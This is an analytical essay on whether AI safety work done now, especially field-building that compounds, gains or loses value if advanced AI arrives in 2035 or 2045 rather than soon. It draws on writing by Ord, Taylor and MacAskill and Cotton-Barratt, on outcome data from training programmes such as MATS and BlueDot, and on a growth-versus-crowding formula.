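# Does AI safety work done now count for more if advanced AI arrives late? The argument from compounding

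## The claim that present safety work is worth more if AI arrives late

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, above all one in which people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Some of the researchers, government advisers, company staff and charitable funders involved expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and others expect it to take a few decades. This disagreement affects what each of them should do now, because a project that needs ten years to produce results is useless if the decisive events come in two.

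People in the field call beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive "timelines". These usually concern transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives three examples of the threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. A reader of the forum copy of the essay objected that these milestones are vague and differ widely from one another. Ord agreed, but replied that the forecast is meant to show when people must have had their effect, for example by solving the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. With a more precise milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs, the forecaster would still have to work out how it relates to that deadline.

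Safety work falls roughly into two kinds, direct work and field-building. Direct work, such as research that makes a current system safer or advice on a pending law, lowers the risk. Field-building increases the capacity for direct work by recruiting, training and mentoring people and founding organisations. The two overlap, since a good research project also attracts and trains researchers.

The last term is leverage, the expected good done by a unit of present effort (such as a year of one person's work or a fixed sum of money) if AI arrives at a particular time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, distinguishes leverage from the probability of each arrival time, and a planner needs both. Someone who thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive in 2045 as in 2027 should still plan mainly for 2027 if a unit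 of effort does more than twice as much good in that case.

### The case for short timelines and the reply from compounding

Many safety workers plan as if AI will arrive soon. If it does, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them makes up more of the total effort and can take on important tasks that nobody else has reached. The field calls this neglectedness. The danger is also greater if AI arrives quickly, so there is more of it to remove. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), points out that people can foresee how AI will develop over a few years much better than they can foresee what will follow a long slump or a change of method. Delaney adds that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline plans is easier than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to switch.

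Delaney makes an exception to that last point for community building, which takes years of successive steps and which nobody can rush at the end. The reply from compounding starts there. Compounding is growth in which what has been gained helps to produce the next gain, as when savings earn interest on earlier interest. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Some present safety work grows. Researchers mentor new researchers, donors invest money or spend it on raising more, and findings show later researchers where to look.
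2. This work grows for as long as there is time before AI arrives.
3. What has grown still helps when AI arrives.
4. Present effort therefore achieves more in worlds where AI arrives late.

Taylor and MacAskill support the second premise with the growth rate of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers and has supplied much of the safety field's funding and staff. It has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and they find it "not implausible" that similar growth will continue for another 10 to 20 years. A quantity doubles in a little over seven years at 10% and a little over three at 25%, so the two ends of the range give very different totals by 2045. Taylor and MacAskill concede that a movement can fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources, but answer that a growth rate can take account of these risks. That is arithmetically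 correct, but the historical figure comes from a movement that has survived so far, so it cannot reflect the full chance of collapse. Someone still has to estimate that chance and subtract it.

Ord supports the first premise with two examples. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. After 17 years it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it achieved thousands of times what one donor would have achieved alone. About ten years before the essay, Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments seek their advice. These examples show that early effort can multiply enormously, but both are successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how many similar projects failed. Ord does not claim that such projects are always the best choice.

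### More resources in total, or more effect per unit

The figure from effective altruism describes a whole community. The argument's conclusion is about a single unit of effort. Two claims are therefore in play, and writers on the subject slide easily from one to the other:

- Worlds in which AI arrives late contain more safety resources in total.
- One unit of present effort achieves more in those worlds.

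The first can be true and the second false. Take invented numbers for an effort that brings one new person into the field today:

- **AI arrives early:** the field has 1,000 workers, and 1 of them is there because of today's effort, which is 0.1% of the field.
- **AI arrives late:** the field has 20,000 workers, and 4 of them are there because of today's effort (the recruit and three people whom the recruit brought in), which is 0.02%.

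If the value of one more worker falls in proportion to the size of the field, because the first people to arrive take the most useful tasks, then today's effort achieves only a fifth as much in the late world as in the early one. The effort has quadrupled, but the field is twenty times larger. If the recruit had led to 40 workers instead of 4, the same effort would achieve twice as much in the late world as in the early one. If every worker were worth the same in a field of any size, even 4 workers would achieve more than 1. The comparison therefore depends on how fast the contribution grows, how fast the rest of the field grows, and how quickly an added worker loses value as the field fills up. Knowing how fast the whole field grows settles only the second of these.

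Taylor and MacAskill are aware of the difficulty, and they use growth to argue both for and against larger reductions in risk on longer timelines. They expect larger reductions because the community will have more money, people and knowledge. But governments, philanthropists and other institutions will also have had longer to notice the danger and increase their spending, so fewer great opportunities will remain, and the risk itself will probably be lower, which leaves less of it to remove. Elsewhere in the note, they take the field's growth as a reason to think that humanity is more likely to avoid an AI takeover if AI comes late. A lower chance of takeover in late worlds is not a reason to aim work at them.

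A worked example in Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) depends on the same point. Someone is considering spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make every later year of their work 40% more effective. The degree breaks even on a simple count of the years before AI arrives, and narrowly wins when Levin spreads the arrival over a range of dates. It loses once Levin also assumes that a given amount of work matters less in later worlds, because there "the rest of the world effectively also gets a boost". Levin admits that the size of this discount is a guess and may be badly wrong. Whatever its size, the 40% improvement has to be weighed against how much everyone else has improved in the meantime. The degree is a one-time improvement that does not compound, so the discount can outweigh it more easily. Field-building that keeps growing has a better chance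 of outpacing the discount, but it also has to be weighed against everyone else's improvement.

### Three arrival dates

Much of the recent discussion uses the Forethought note's three dates for the full automation of AI research and development, the point at which AI systems can do all the work of building better AI. This would happen inside AI companies or government projects, whereas Ord's threshold concerns the wider world, so the two may fall in different years.

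On short timelines, advanced AI arrives at the end of 2027. One of today's leading American companies very likely develops it first, and software improvements then rapidly increase its capabilities. The world looks much as it did when the note appeared in January 2026: few governments or industries outside software have adopted AI on a large scale, the US government has made no major investment in safety research, and there is no binding international agreement. Safety organisations and donors are fairly rich, because many hold investments in AI companies that take safety seriously, but they cannot spend most of the money well in the time left, and safety work done now has almost no time to compound.

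On medium timelines, advanced AI arrives at the end of 2035. The United States probably still leads, but there is a substantial chance that China does, especially if it has learned to make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders, perhaps after progress stalled and most investment stopped. AI systems at least as capable as those of early 2026 have had a decade to spread, so institutions are more used to them and better able to adopt their successors. AI-written propaganda and the risk of engineered disease have also had a decade to grow.

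Long timelines put the date at the end of 2045. China and the United States are about equally likely to be in the lead, and AI has been part of ordinary economic life for years. The safety community has had two more decades to build up resources and understanding, although Taylor and MacAskill warn that it may lack great funding opportunities if the field has become crowded or the main developers are in China. Capabilities probably rise more slowly after automation than they would have in 2027, so there could be a period when donors can hire AI systems of roughly human ability to do safety research. Donors could then buy a great deal of work at once, without years of recruiting and training, and money saved until then might be worth more than its growth alone would suggest.

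The three worlds therefore differ in much more than the time available for growth. For instance, knowing someone who works at a leading AI company is valuable in 2027. By 2045 that person may run the company, or the company may no longer matter.

Taylor and MacAskill deliberately leave aside how likely each date is. Forecasts are consistent with all three. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. Levin, who largely defers to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, suggests a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031.

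### How the question arose

The arguments in this dispute predate the present forecasts. In July 2014 Ord argued, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, that labour which produces growth is best done early and research on specific dangers later. Within days a reader countered that if AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and much of the safety research will come after the first 20, a researcher's relative contribution is larger if AI arrives in 10. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built models around a similar idea: because extra work brings diminishing returns and more people will join later, people should, other things being equal, prefer to work early and on risks that may come early.

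Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, posed the question in its current form on 5 November 2020, in a post titled *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* Kokotajlo's timelines had been getting shorter. Kokotajlo wrote that if short timelines meant safety was more neglected, then perhaps one should give them more weight than their probability alone would justify.

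The answers on the forum LessWrong raised most of the points in the later debate. One recommended gathering general-purpose resources for the long run, especially knowledge, because nobody can tell far in advance which specific action will matter. Another accepted that savings, salaries and communities grow with time, but thought this a weak reason to favour long timelines because the field did not lack money. Knowledge was scarcer and would also accumulate, but if AI is close, people already know more about what it will look like. The answer tentatively treated these two effects as cancelling out. A third answer questioned whether there would be more resources for safety if AI arrived late. It predicted that safety would be most neglected if AI came either very soon or very late, because a very long wait would probably mean that interest in AI had collapsed and that the people who had warned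 about it looked like discredited doomsayers.

In the comment thread, Kokotajlo granted that the community around the forum would grow in size, wealth and knowledge, but still favoured short timelines. Kokotajlo argued that power over AI would move away from the United States and the two companies where the community had contacts, OpenAI and DeepMind, towards larger firms and governments, and that other mishaps would reduce the community's influence in the meantime. The other participant thought Kokotajlo was inferring the fortunes of one member from those of a large group, which is like predicting a person's income from national GDP. On the mishaps, this participant said that a discount rate has to be compared with a rate of return, and that the open question was whether the community could earn an unusually high return.

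Several contributions in 2026 added figures and scenarios to these positions but did not settle them. Taylor and MacAskill published their note on 22 January. On 18 March, Ord advised planning for a broad range of arrival dates and said that people working on AI probably underrate projects that need five years or more. Delaney then listed movement building among the reasons to act on longer timelines and neglectedness among the reasons to act on shorter ones, and slightly favoured acting on shorter ones. In June, Levin also favoured acting on shorter timelines, but doubted that the field's actual division of effort was far wrong.

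The argument depends first on which kinds of safety work compound and which merely last or fade. For work that does compound, it depends on how much a unit of it is worth by the time AI arrives, after allowing for the growth of everyone else's work. It also depends on how fast the field has grown, how much of that growth its own recruiters and funders caused, and whether the growth can continue for another ten or twenty years. Another question is whether research, contacts and reputation built up now will still be useful with the AI systems and institutions of 2035 or 2045. The practical questions are when people who have been building capacity should start using it, and which arrival dates a particular person or funder should work for, since nobody knows the date.

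## Sorting work by whether it compounds

The argument from compounding applies only to work that compounds, and much useful safety work does not. A project compounds if its output raises the rate at which people can produce more of the same, rather than adding a fixed amount once. For example, a workshop might bring ten researchers into the field. If they recruit and train others, who do the same in turn, the number keeps rising until advanced AI arrives. If they only do research, the number stays at ten or falls as people leave. Those researchers would still have more years to work if AI arrived late, but that gain grows only linearly with time.

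Some knock-on effects are too weak to compound. Suppose each recruit brings in, over a whole career, an average of R people who would not otherwise have joined. Recruiting compounds only if R is above 1. If R is 0.5, one recruit leads to half a person, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R), or two people including the first, however long the wait. If R is 1.5 and a newcomer takes five years to bring in the next group, each group is 50% larger than the last, or about 8% growth a year.

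Work that takes years to pay off doesn't always compound either. In the 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord's examples of such work include founding a field or an organisation, writing a book, completing a PhD, advancing through a government career and training students. A new field can compound, and so can training a student who later teaches, but a PhD only makes one person better at research. Ord's book *The Precipice*, on threats to humanity's survival, is harder to classify. Ord often meets people who began working on those threats after reading it, so it may have started chains of recruits, but their length depends on what the readers did next.

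### Ord's five effects

Ord's 2014 essay, which recommended doing growth work early, contains a fuller scheme, with one effect that favours later work and four that favour earlier work. The essay is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Nearsightedness is a reason to wait, because people see a threat more clearly when it is close. Other things being equal, an hour of labour is therefore worth more the later it comes. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was a better route.

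Course setting is best done early, because a movement heading in the wrong direction loses more the longer it continues. Ord's example is a community that trains specialists for one risk when it should be training generalists. Self-improvement means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management, political influence or a lower chance that an organisation collapses. An earlier gain is useful for more years. Growth means using labour now to have more labour later, through investment, fundraising or movement building.

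The last effect, serial depth, applies to work whose stages must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain of this effect. Deep research might need many successive stages, but the business examples Ord knew of took a couple of years at most.

Of the four effects that favour early work, only growth compounds. Serial depth is a scheduling constraint. Course setting and self-improvement multiply later work by some factor. They are worth more if there is more later work, but the factor does not increase.

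Ord also limited what counts as growth. Movement building can grow by double-digit percentages until most of the easily reached people have joined, and then it levels off. Ord imagined an organisation that grows from raising \$10,000 a year to raising \$1,000,000 a year. If it will raise the higher amount for most of the remaining time, planners should treat the change as a one-time improvement. The organisation then raises as much in 2045 as in 2035, so ten extra years add ten equal annual sums.

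Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on a better direction could produce ten times as much value. These estimates are guesses, not based on data, and they assumed a long wait. Ord relied on an expert survey in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. When less time is left, researchers can see the problem better and recruits have fewer years to bring in others, so both effects should be smaller.

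A third number in the essay, Ord's view that one early hour of movement building could produce a hundred later hours, combines a one-time gain with compounding growth. Taylor and MacAskill report growth of 10–25% a year for effective altruism, which would multiply a quantity by between 2.4 and 7.5 over nine years. Most of a hundredfold gain by 2035 would therefore have to come from the one-time gain, as when an afternoon's conversation persuades someone to spend a year on the problem. Much of that gain would still be there if AI came in two or three years.

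Direct research can also contribute to growth, as Ord acknowledged. Early papers can show whether a risk is credible, make the subject respectable enough for mainstream academics to join, and give a movement something concrete to raise money and recruit with. Ord advised doing early research for those effects.

### How each resource grows

Invested money has the most dependable feedback loop, because the returns earn further returns and the process doesn't depend on anyone staying enthusiastic. But it grows slowly. At 3% a year after inflation, money set aside at the end of 2026 would be worth about 1.75 times as much at the end of 2045. Shares in AI companies might do far better, but Taylor and MacAskill warn in the Forethought note that the longer the wait, the more likely it is that a slump will make their value crash or that other firms will overtake today's leaders. Spending on fundraising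 can bring faster growth for a few years, until the fundraisers have used up the easy opportunities.

If recruits bring in more recruits, their number could grow faster than any investment, but each round of recruiting depends on people's choices. A recruit has to stay and care enough about the problem to persuade others who would not have joined anyway. Ord warned that very rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse, and either would weaken later rounds.

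Training researchers who later become mentors creates a slower version of the same loop, because newcomers need years of experience before they can teach well. In a 2024 survey of alumni of MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. The least helpful mentors generally had little time for their fellows or little mentoring experience. A programme's recent graduates are therefore likely to be its weaker mentors, and teaching takes good researchers away from their research.

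Findings make later research easier when other people can use them as tools, for example a method for inspecting neural networks, a set of test problems or a clear statement of what needs solving. A measurement of how one model behaves gives the next researcher much less to build on. Research does compound in this way, but the effect is hard to measure. MATS counts more than 215 publications by its fellows and over 17,000 citations, which shows that others read the work but not how much effort it saved them. Some findings also lose their value as AI systems change.

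Institutions gain staff, budget and authority, and each helps to win the others. GovAI, a research and training organisation for AI governance, grew from about 30 full-time staff to 40 during 2025, and its spending almost doubled to \$11.9 million, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One of its researchers was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Good work earned GovAI a reputation, which brought grants that paid for more work and invitations that informed it. But the money comes from philanthropic funders rather than from what GovAI produces, so the loop stops if they lose interest or run out.

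Careers have the weakest feedback loop. Each promotion makes the next one easier, and Taylor and MacAskill give the example of politicians who use state offices as stepping stones to more influential ones. But one person can hold only one post at a time, and promotions eventually run out. In Ord's terms this is self-improvement, which turns into growth when the senior person hires, funds or promotes others who go on to do the same.

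### What the training programmes report

Training programmes are the best place to look for evidence on the people loops, because they record who attended and what those people did afterwards. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, usually for around three months, and ran three cohorts in 2026. GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington. BlueDot Impact runs much larger and cheaper courses, and its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows one intake until 2024. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn to trace the careers of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI.

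| Programme | People counted | Share working in the field | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% | None |
| GovAI | Alumni a year after the fellowship | About 60%, in AI governance | None |
| BlueDot Impact | 342 people offered places in 2022 | 36%, against 5% on entry | The same people beforehand |
| *Where do AI safety fellows go?* | 647 profiles | About 80% | None |

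The roughly 80% figure for the nine fellowships is the least reliable. The author judged by eye, with some help from AI tools, who was working in AI safety, and estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. People who leave a field have less reason to advertise a fellowship in it. If none of the missing alumni stayed, the true share would be between 27% and 40%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how far the true share could be from 80%.

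A high share is weak evidence in any case, because these programmes select people who already want to do the work. BlueDot's analysis is the most informative because BlueDot tried to separate the effect of the course from that of selection. Of its 342 students, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied, and 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. BlueDot believes most of the other 20 would be doing something else without the course. By that reckoning, the course accounts for at most about a fifth of the newcomers, though it may have helped the other 85 start sooner or work better. This estimate relies on application forms and an alumni survey, and it leaves out the 108 applicants BlueDot turned away that year, who would make a natural comparison group.

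The cost per person also depends on this distinction. The course cost roughly £440 a student, which comes to about £1,400 for each newcomer and about £7,500 for each of the 20. That is still cheap for a career. MATS is far more intensive and gives each fellow a \$19,200 stipend and \$24,000 of computing, besides housing, food and travel. If 75% of alumni stay in the field, the stipend and computing alone come to about \$58,000 for each one who stays. Without a comparison group, nobody can calculate the cost for each person who would not otherwise be in the field.

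Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, has suggested a comparison group of junior researchers who win a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. MATS could also follow the people it nearly accepted. In summer 2026, according to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied, about 120 received offers and about 63 more went on a waiting list. Those on the list are close in ability to those who got in, so a difference in their later careers would be some evidence of the programme's effect. The follow-up would have to account for people who reapply, since MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of that summer's applicants had applied before.

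A 2025 survey of 123 alumni does not fill the gap. MATS warns that those who chose to respond were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Skill adds to what the field can do, but a résumé or reference may only determine which of several able candidates gets a job, without enlarging the field.

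MATS does not publish the share of fellows who later train others, which is the most important number for compounding, but it does name examples. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, now mentors and runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, and MATS quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Nina Panickssery, a fellow in 2023, joined the AI company Anthropic and has since mentored several cohorts, according to an archived copy of the MATS site. About 10% of alumni have helped to found a safety organisation or research team, according to MATS, and these can hire and train people too.

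We can estimate from the published figures how large the missing share would have to be. With 120 fellows and 100 mentors, each mentor trains 1.2 people per cohort, or six over five cohorts. If 75% of fellows stay in the field, about 22% of those who stay must become mentors for each fellow to lead to one more. If mentors serve for ten cohorts, 11% is enough. Both thresholds assume that every fellow would have been lost to the field without the programme. If only a fifth would have been lost, as in BlueDot's estimate, 56% of those who stay would have to mentor for ten cohorts, and with five cohorts even 100% would not be enough. Mentoring alone might therefore pass the test or fail it badly, depending on two quantities that nobody has measured.

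### Giving What We Can and AI governance

To correct for the hindsight in Ord's two examples, we would have to count the pledges, movements and research fields that people tried to start at about the same time. The failure rate matters because the rewards are uneven. If one attempt in a hundred achieves a thousand times what its founder could have done alone, and the rest achieve nothing, the average attempt is still worth ten times the founder's own work. If only one in two thousand succeeds on that scale, the average attempt is worth half the founder's own work.

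Giving What We Can's *Our impact* estimates that an average member will donate \$100,000 over the life of the pledge, of which about \$15,000 is extra giving after discounts for time, the quality of the charities and what the person would have given anyway. Ten thousand pledges then amount to 1,500 undiscounted ones, which reduces Ord's "thousands of times" to the low thousands. That is still very large, but it is the return to founding the organisation. In 2025 the organisation spent \$2.3 million and caused an estimated \$16 million in donations, about seven dollars for each dollar spent. A separate analysis, *GWWC's giving multiplier*, puts the return on an additional dollar in 2025 at about \$13, with high uncertainty. Someone who joins or funds the organisation today should expect a return of roughly that size.

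Those returns are also one-time multipliers. A donation to a health charity does good, but it doesn't recruit another donor. Growth would have to come from members of Giving What We Can (GWWC) who persuade others to join, and *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation* left indirect effects of that kind out of its model. The membership figures suggest that this kind of growth has weakened. Membership grew by an average of about 70% a year between 2009, when there were two founders, and the end of 2025, when there were 10,000 members, but the 1,080 people who joined in 2025 increased it by only about 12%. If members did most of the recruiting, the number of newcomers would rise with the number of members. But Klijnstra, who works on the organisation's growth, says that the 2026 target of about 1,500 would only roughly match its best year so far, so more people joined in an earlier year, when the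 membership was smaller, than in 2025. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that the organisation enlarged its core team from 10 to 16 and that new pledges and pledge donations rose by 20–30%. That looks more like growth from added staff and money than growth from members recruiting others.

In AI governance, it is hard to say how much of the field's growth its founders caused. When GovAI began, ten years before its 2025 report, the most impressive AI systems were, in its director's words, "more or less toys". AI has since become a major concern of governments, which would have needed advisers whether or not anyone had founded a field. Applications for GovAI's fellowships nearly doubled in a year, from 9,700 to 18,000, probably in large part because of public interest in AI. The founders' contribution may have been to train people and develop ideas in time for this demand. That was valuable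 and depended on starting early, but it doesn't mean the founders caused the hundreds of careers that followed.

### Field-building that builds nothing further

Field-building has a reputation for multiplying, so projects can be labeled as multipliers when they are not. Kidd argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that founders and field-builders have multiplier effects on recruiting and training, and that the field needs them to grow ten to a hundred times larger in eight years. One commenter replied that such effects are "difficult to get and easy to overestimate", because recruits easily drift from the real problem to an easier one that does not matter.

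Outreach is a common example of work that appears to grow the field but mostly doesn't, because the training programmes already have plenty of applicants. GovAI had 18,000 applications for 81 fellowships in 2025. The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. Kidd reports that applications from would-be mentors were growing by 50% a year and applications from fellows even faster, while the number of working researchers grew by 25%. An outreach project that adds one more good applicant mostly changes who gets a place, whereas a project that adds a place, a capable mentor or an organisation able to employ the graduates enlarges the field. The same outreach might have compounded when programmes had unfilled places, so whether a project compounds can change even if its activities stay the same.

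A programme can also train people for roles that do not help it grow. Clay (2025) argues that the training pipeline favours researchers, although the field's leaders agree that research is not the most neglected role. GovAI reports increasing demand for managers and for operations and communications staff, and created a fellowship track for them in 2026. If managers are scarce, a hundred more researchers will not lead to another hundred. MATS now has a track for founders and field-builders. In one of its streams, under BlueDot's chief executive, fellows can work directly on making part of the field grow faster.

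Adding up the intakes of all the programmes also overstates growth, because it counts people twice if they take a second fellowship. In *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 21.5% of the 647 people had taken at least one other fellowship. A second fellowship may still be just what a person needs.

Recruiting for AI safety can lead people to work on making AI more capable instead. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, one person described helping to recruit through workshops for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, between 2018 and 2020. The most obvious effect on any participant was that someone with no previous interest in AI safety left an unrelated job to work on AI capabilities at OpenAI. The recruiter still thought the workshops had probably done good overall. But when recruits go on to recruit others, harm can multiply as easily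 as benefit, and the original recruiter sees little of what happens beyond the first recruits.

The same thread contains a dispute about whether MATS fellows have become worse as the cohorts have grown. A critic said that half of them could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd denied this and said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. But MATS's own analysis of May 2026 found that average ratings were flat, at 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. These ratings are irrelevant to compounding because they measure how well someone did research for a few months, and an excellent researcher with no interest in the larger problem may never bring in anyone else.

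To judge whether a programme compounds, a funder can ask whom its alumni have trained, hired or persuaded, and whether those people would have entered the field anyway. MATS and BlueDot have both been running since 2021, long enough for some answers to exist. Funders can also use this question to find projects that compound despite being classed as direct work. If a technical project produces a method that dozens of people adopt and a few students who go on to lead their own teams, it has done more to build the field than a recruitment drive whose recruits brought in no one else.

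## Calculating what a unit of present effort is worth later

A funder who finds a programme that compounds still has to work out whether money spent on it now achieves more if AI arrives late. The calculation below is this report's own, although Cotton-Barratt reached the main result by a different method in 2015.

### The formula

One unit of effort could be one capable person who joins the field today because of a programme. The contribution growth rate, m, is the yearly growth of everything that follows from this unit. This includes the people the recruit brings in, the people they bring in, and so on, but excludes anyone who quits or would have joined anyway. After T years, one unit has become (1 + m)^T units. If the work doesn't grow, m is 0 and there is still one unit. If m is 20%, one person becomes 1.2 people after one year, 1.44 after two and about 5.2 after nine.

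The field also grows. Let g, the field growth rate, be the yearly growth of all resources devoted to AI safety, including those of governments and companies. After T years the field is (1 + g)^T times its present size.

An extra unit of effort is usually worth less in a larger field, and θ (theta) measures how quickly its value falls as the field grows. If θ is 1, doubling the field halves the value of an extra unit. If θ is 0.5, the unit keeps about 71% of its value, and if θ is 0, it keeps all of it. If the field grows by a fraction g each year, the value of an extra unit after T years is its value today divided by (1 + g)^(θT).

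Multiplying the number of units by the value of each gives the formula:

relative value = (1 + m)^T / (1 + g)^(θT)

A result of 2 means that today's effort does twice as much good if AI arrives in T years as it would if AI arrived now. The result covers only leverage, so a planner still has to multiply it by the probability of each date and by factors for other differences between the worlds. For instance, Taylor and MacAskill estimate in the Forethought note that avoiding an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in 2035 than in 2027, because the future people would keep is likely to be better.

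A good piece of research from 2026 is worth less in 2035 if the field has grown, because someone else would probably have done it by then. Without the 2026 paper, a researcher in 2030 would write it instead of something less important, so the field of 2035 would lack only that less important paper. If later researchers needed the 2026 paper before they could start, it also sped up their work, and that gain should be counted in m.

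### Results for 2035 and 2045

Counting from the end of 2026, arrival of advanced AI at the end of 2035 is 9 years away and arrival at the end of 2045 is 19. If the field grows by a steady 20% a year, a round number chosen for illustration, it will be 5.2 times its present size in 2035 and 32 times in 2045. The table gives the value of one unit of present effort, where 1 is its value if AI arrived today.

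| Type of work | m | θ | AI arrives in 2035 | AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 0% | 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Slow field-building | 10% | 1 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Field-building that keeps pace with the field | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast field-building | 30% | 1 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Direct work | 0% | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Field-building that keeps pace with the field | 20% | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.7 |

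If θ is 1, direct work loses four fifths of its value by 2035 and almost all of it by 2045. Field-building at 10% a year also loses value, even though one recruit has become more than six by 2045. Field-building gains value only in the 30% row. If θ is 0.5, today's effort needs only to grow as fast as the field to be worth several times more in the late worlds.

Comparing entries along a row shows which arrival date gives a kind of work the most leverage, while comparing them down a column shows which kind of work is best for a given date. The two comparisons can lead to different decisions. If θ is 1 and AI arrives in 2035, field-building at 20% is worth about five times as much as direct work that would have been equally valuable today, so someone certain of that date should recruit. But the same row is flat, so it is no reason to care more about 2035 than about an earlier date. In 2015,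 Cotton-Barratt similarly concluded that work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, but that this alone doesn't make late arrival the better target.

A one-time gain, such as a year of recruiting that brings in three people almost at once, triples every entry in its row. That year is therefore worth more in a late world than in an earlier one only if AI arrives in the earlier one before the recruits can do anything useful.

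If the rates are constant, the relative value either rises every year or falls every year, so a middle date such as 2035 can never be the best. Anyone who thinks it is must believe that a rate will change, for example because recruiting will slow down, or rely on something outside the formula.

### When growth and crowding cancel

When θ is 1 and m equals g, the numerator and denominator of the formula are equal, so the result is 1 whatever the date. At θ = 1, the value of a contribution depends only on the percentage by which it enlarges the field. One recruit in a field of 1,000 people adds 0.1%. If the recruit's line grows as fast as the field, by 2045 it will have 32 people in a field of 32,000, which is still 0.1%. The same would be true if both grew at 5% or at 50%. Fast growth of the field is therefore not by itself a reason to favour late worlds.

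Present effort is worth more later only if 1 + m exceeds (1 + g)^θ, or roughly, if m exceeds θ times g. In a field growing by 20% a year, the contribution has to grow by more than 9.5% a year if θ is 0.5, 20% if θ is 1, and 31% if θ is 1.5.

Few contributions can grow much faster than the field for long. A line of recruits growing at 30% a year in a field growing at 20% increases its share of the field by about 8% a year. One recruit's line can do this for decades and remain a tiny part of the field. But if the programmes that now supply a quarter of the field's work all grew at 30%, their output would exceed the field's total by 2045, which is impossible. If a funder receives similar figures from every large programme, either some of the figures are wrong or the field is growing faster than 20%.

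Cotton-Barratt reached the cancellation by comparing two simple models. In the direct-work model, work today has no effect on later work (m = 0 in this report's notation). In the growth model, all growth comes from work already done (m = g), so a 1% increase in the work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on, and the benefit of the increase doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Both models assume θ = 1.

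Cotton-Barratt then asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates to put into the models. They compared roughly human-level AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving 20 to 70 years after 2015. The median answers were that:

- early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival;
- present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, because people could see it more clearly;
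- the late problem would receive ten times as many resources in total;
- the late problem had already received three times as much work.

The direct-work model multiplies the first three numbers and gives 3.3, so a unit of work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as one aimed at late arrival. The growth model multiplies the first and last numbers and gives 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable. With the same estimates, changing only the assumption about compounding reverses the recommendation. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models.

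The estimates are weak. Eight people answered the question about probability and five answered each of the others, with widely differing answers. Combining all the lowest answers in the direct-work model gives 0.12, and combining all the highest gives 153. The probabilities are also out of date. A forecast like Levin's, which gives even odds of full automation by March 2031, makes arrival by 2035 at least as likely as later arrival. The growth model would then favour early arrival by three to one or more if the other estimates still held. Probability matters much more once growth and crowding cancel.

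### Why people often assume logarithmic returns

If θ is 1, returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. Doubling a field from 1,000 people to 2,000 then does as much good as doubling it from 32,000 to 64,000, although the second doubling takes 32 times as many new people.

The usual argument for this assumption starts from not knowing how much work a problem will take. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay from a research group to which Cotton-Barratt belonged, considers a problem that people solve completely once they have put in a certain amount of work, and not at all before. Nobody knows that amount, even to the nearest factor of ten, so the essay proposes treating it as equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in a plausible range.

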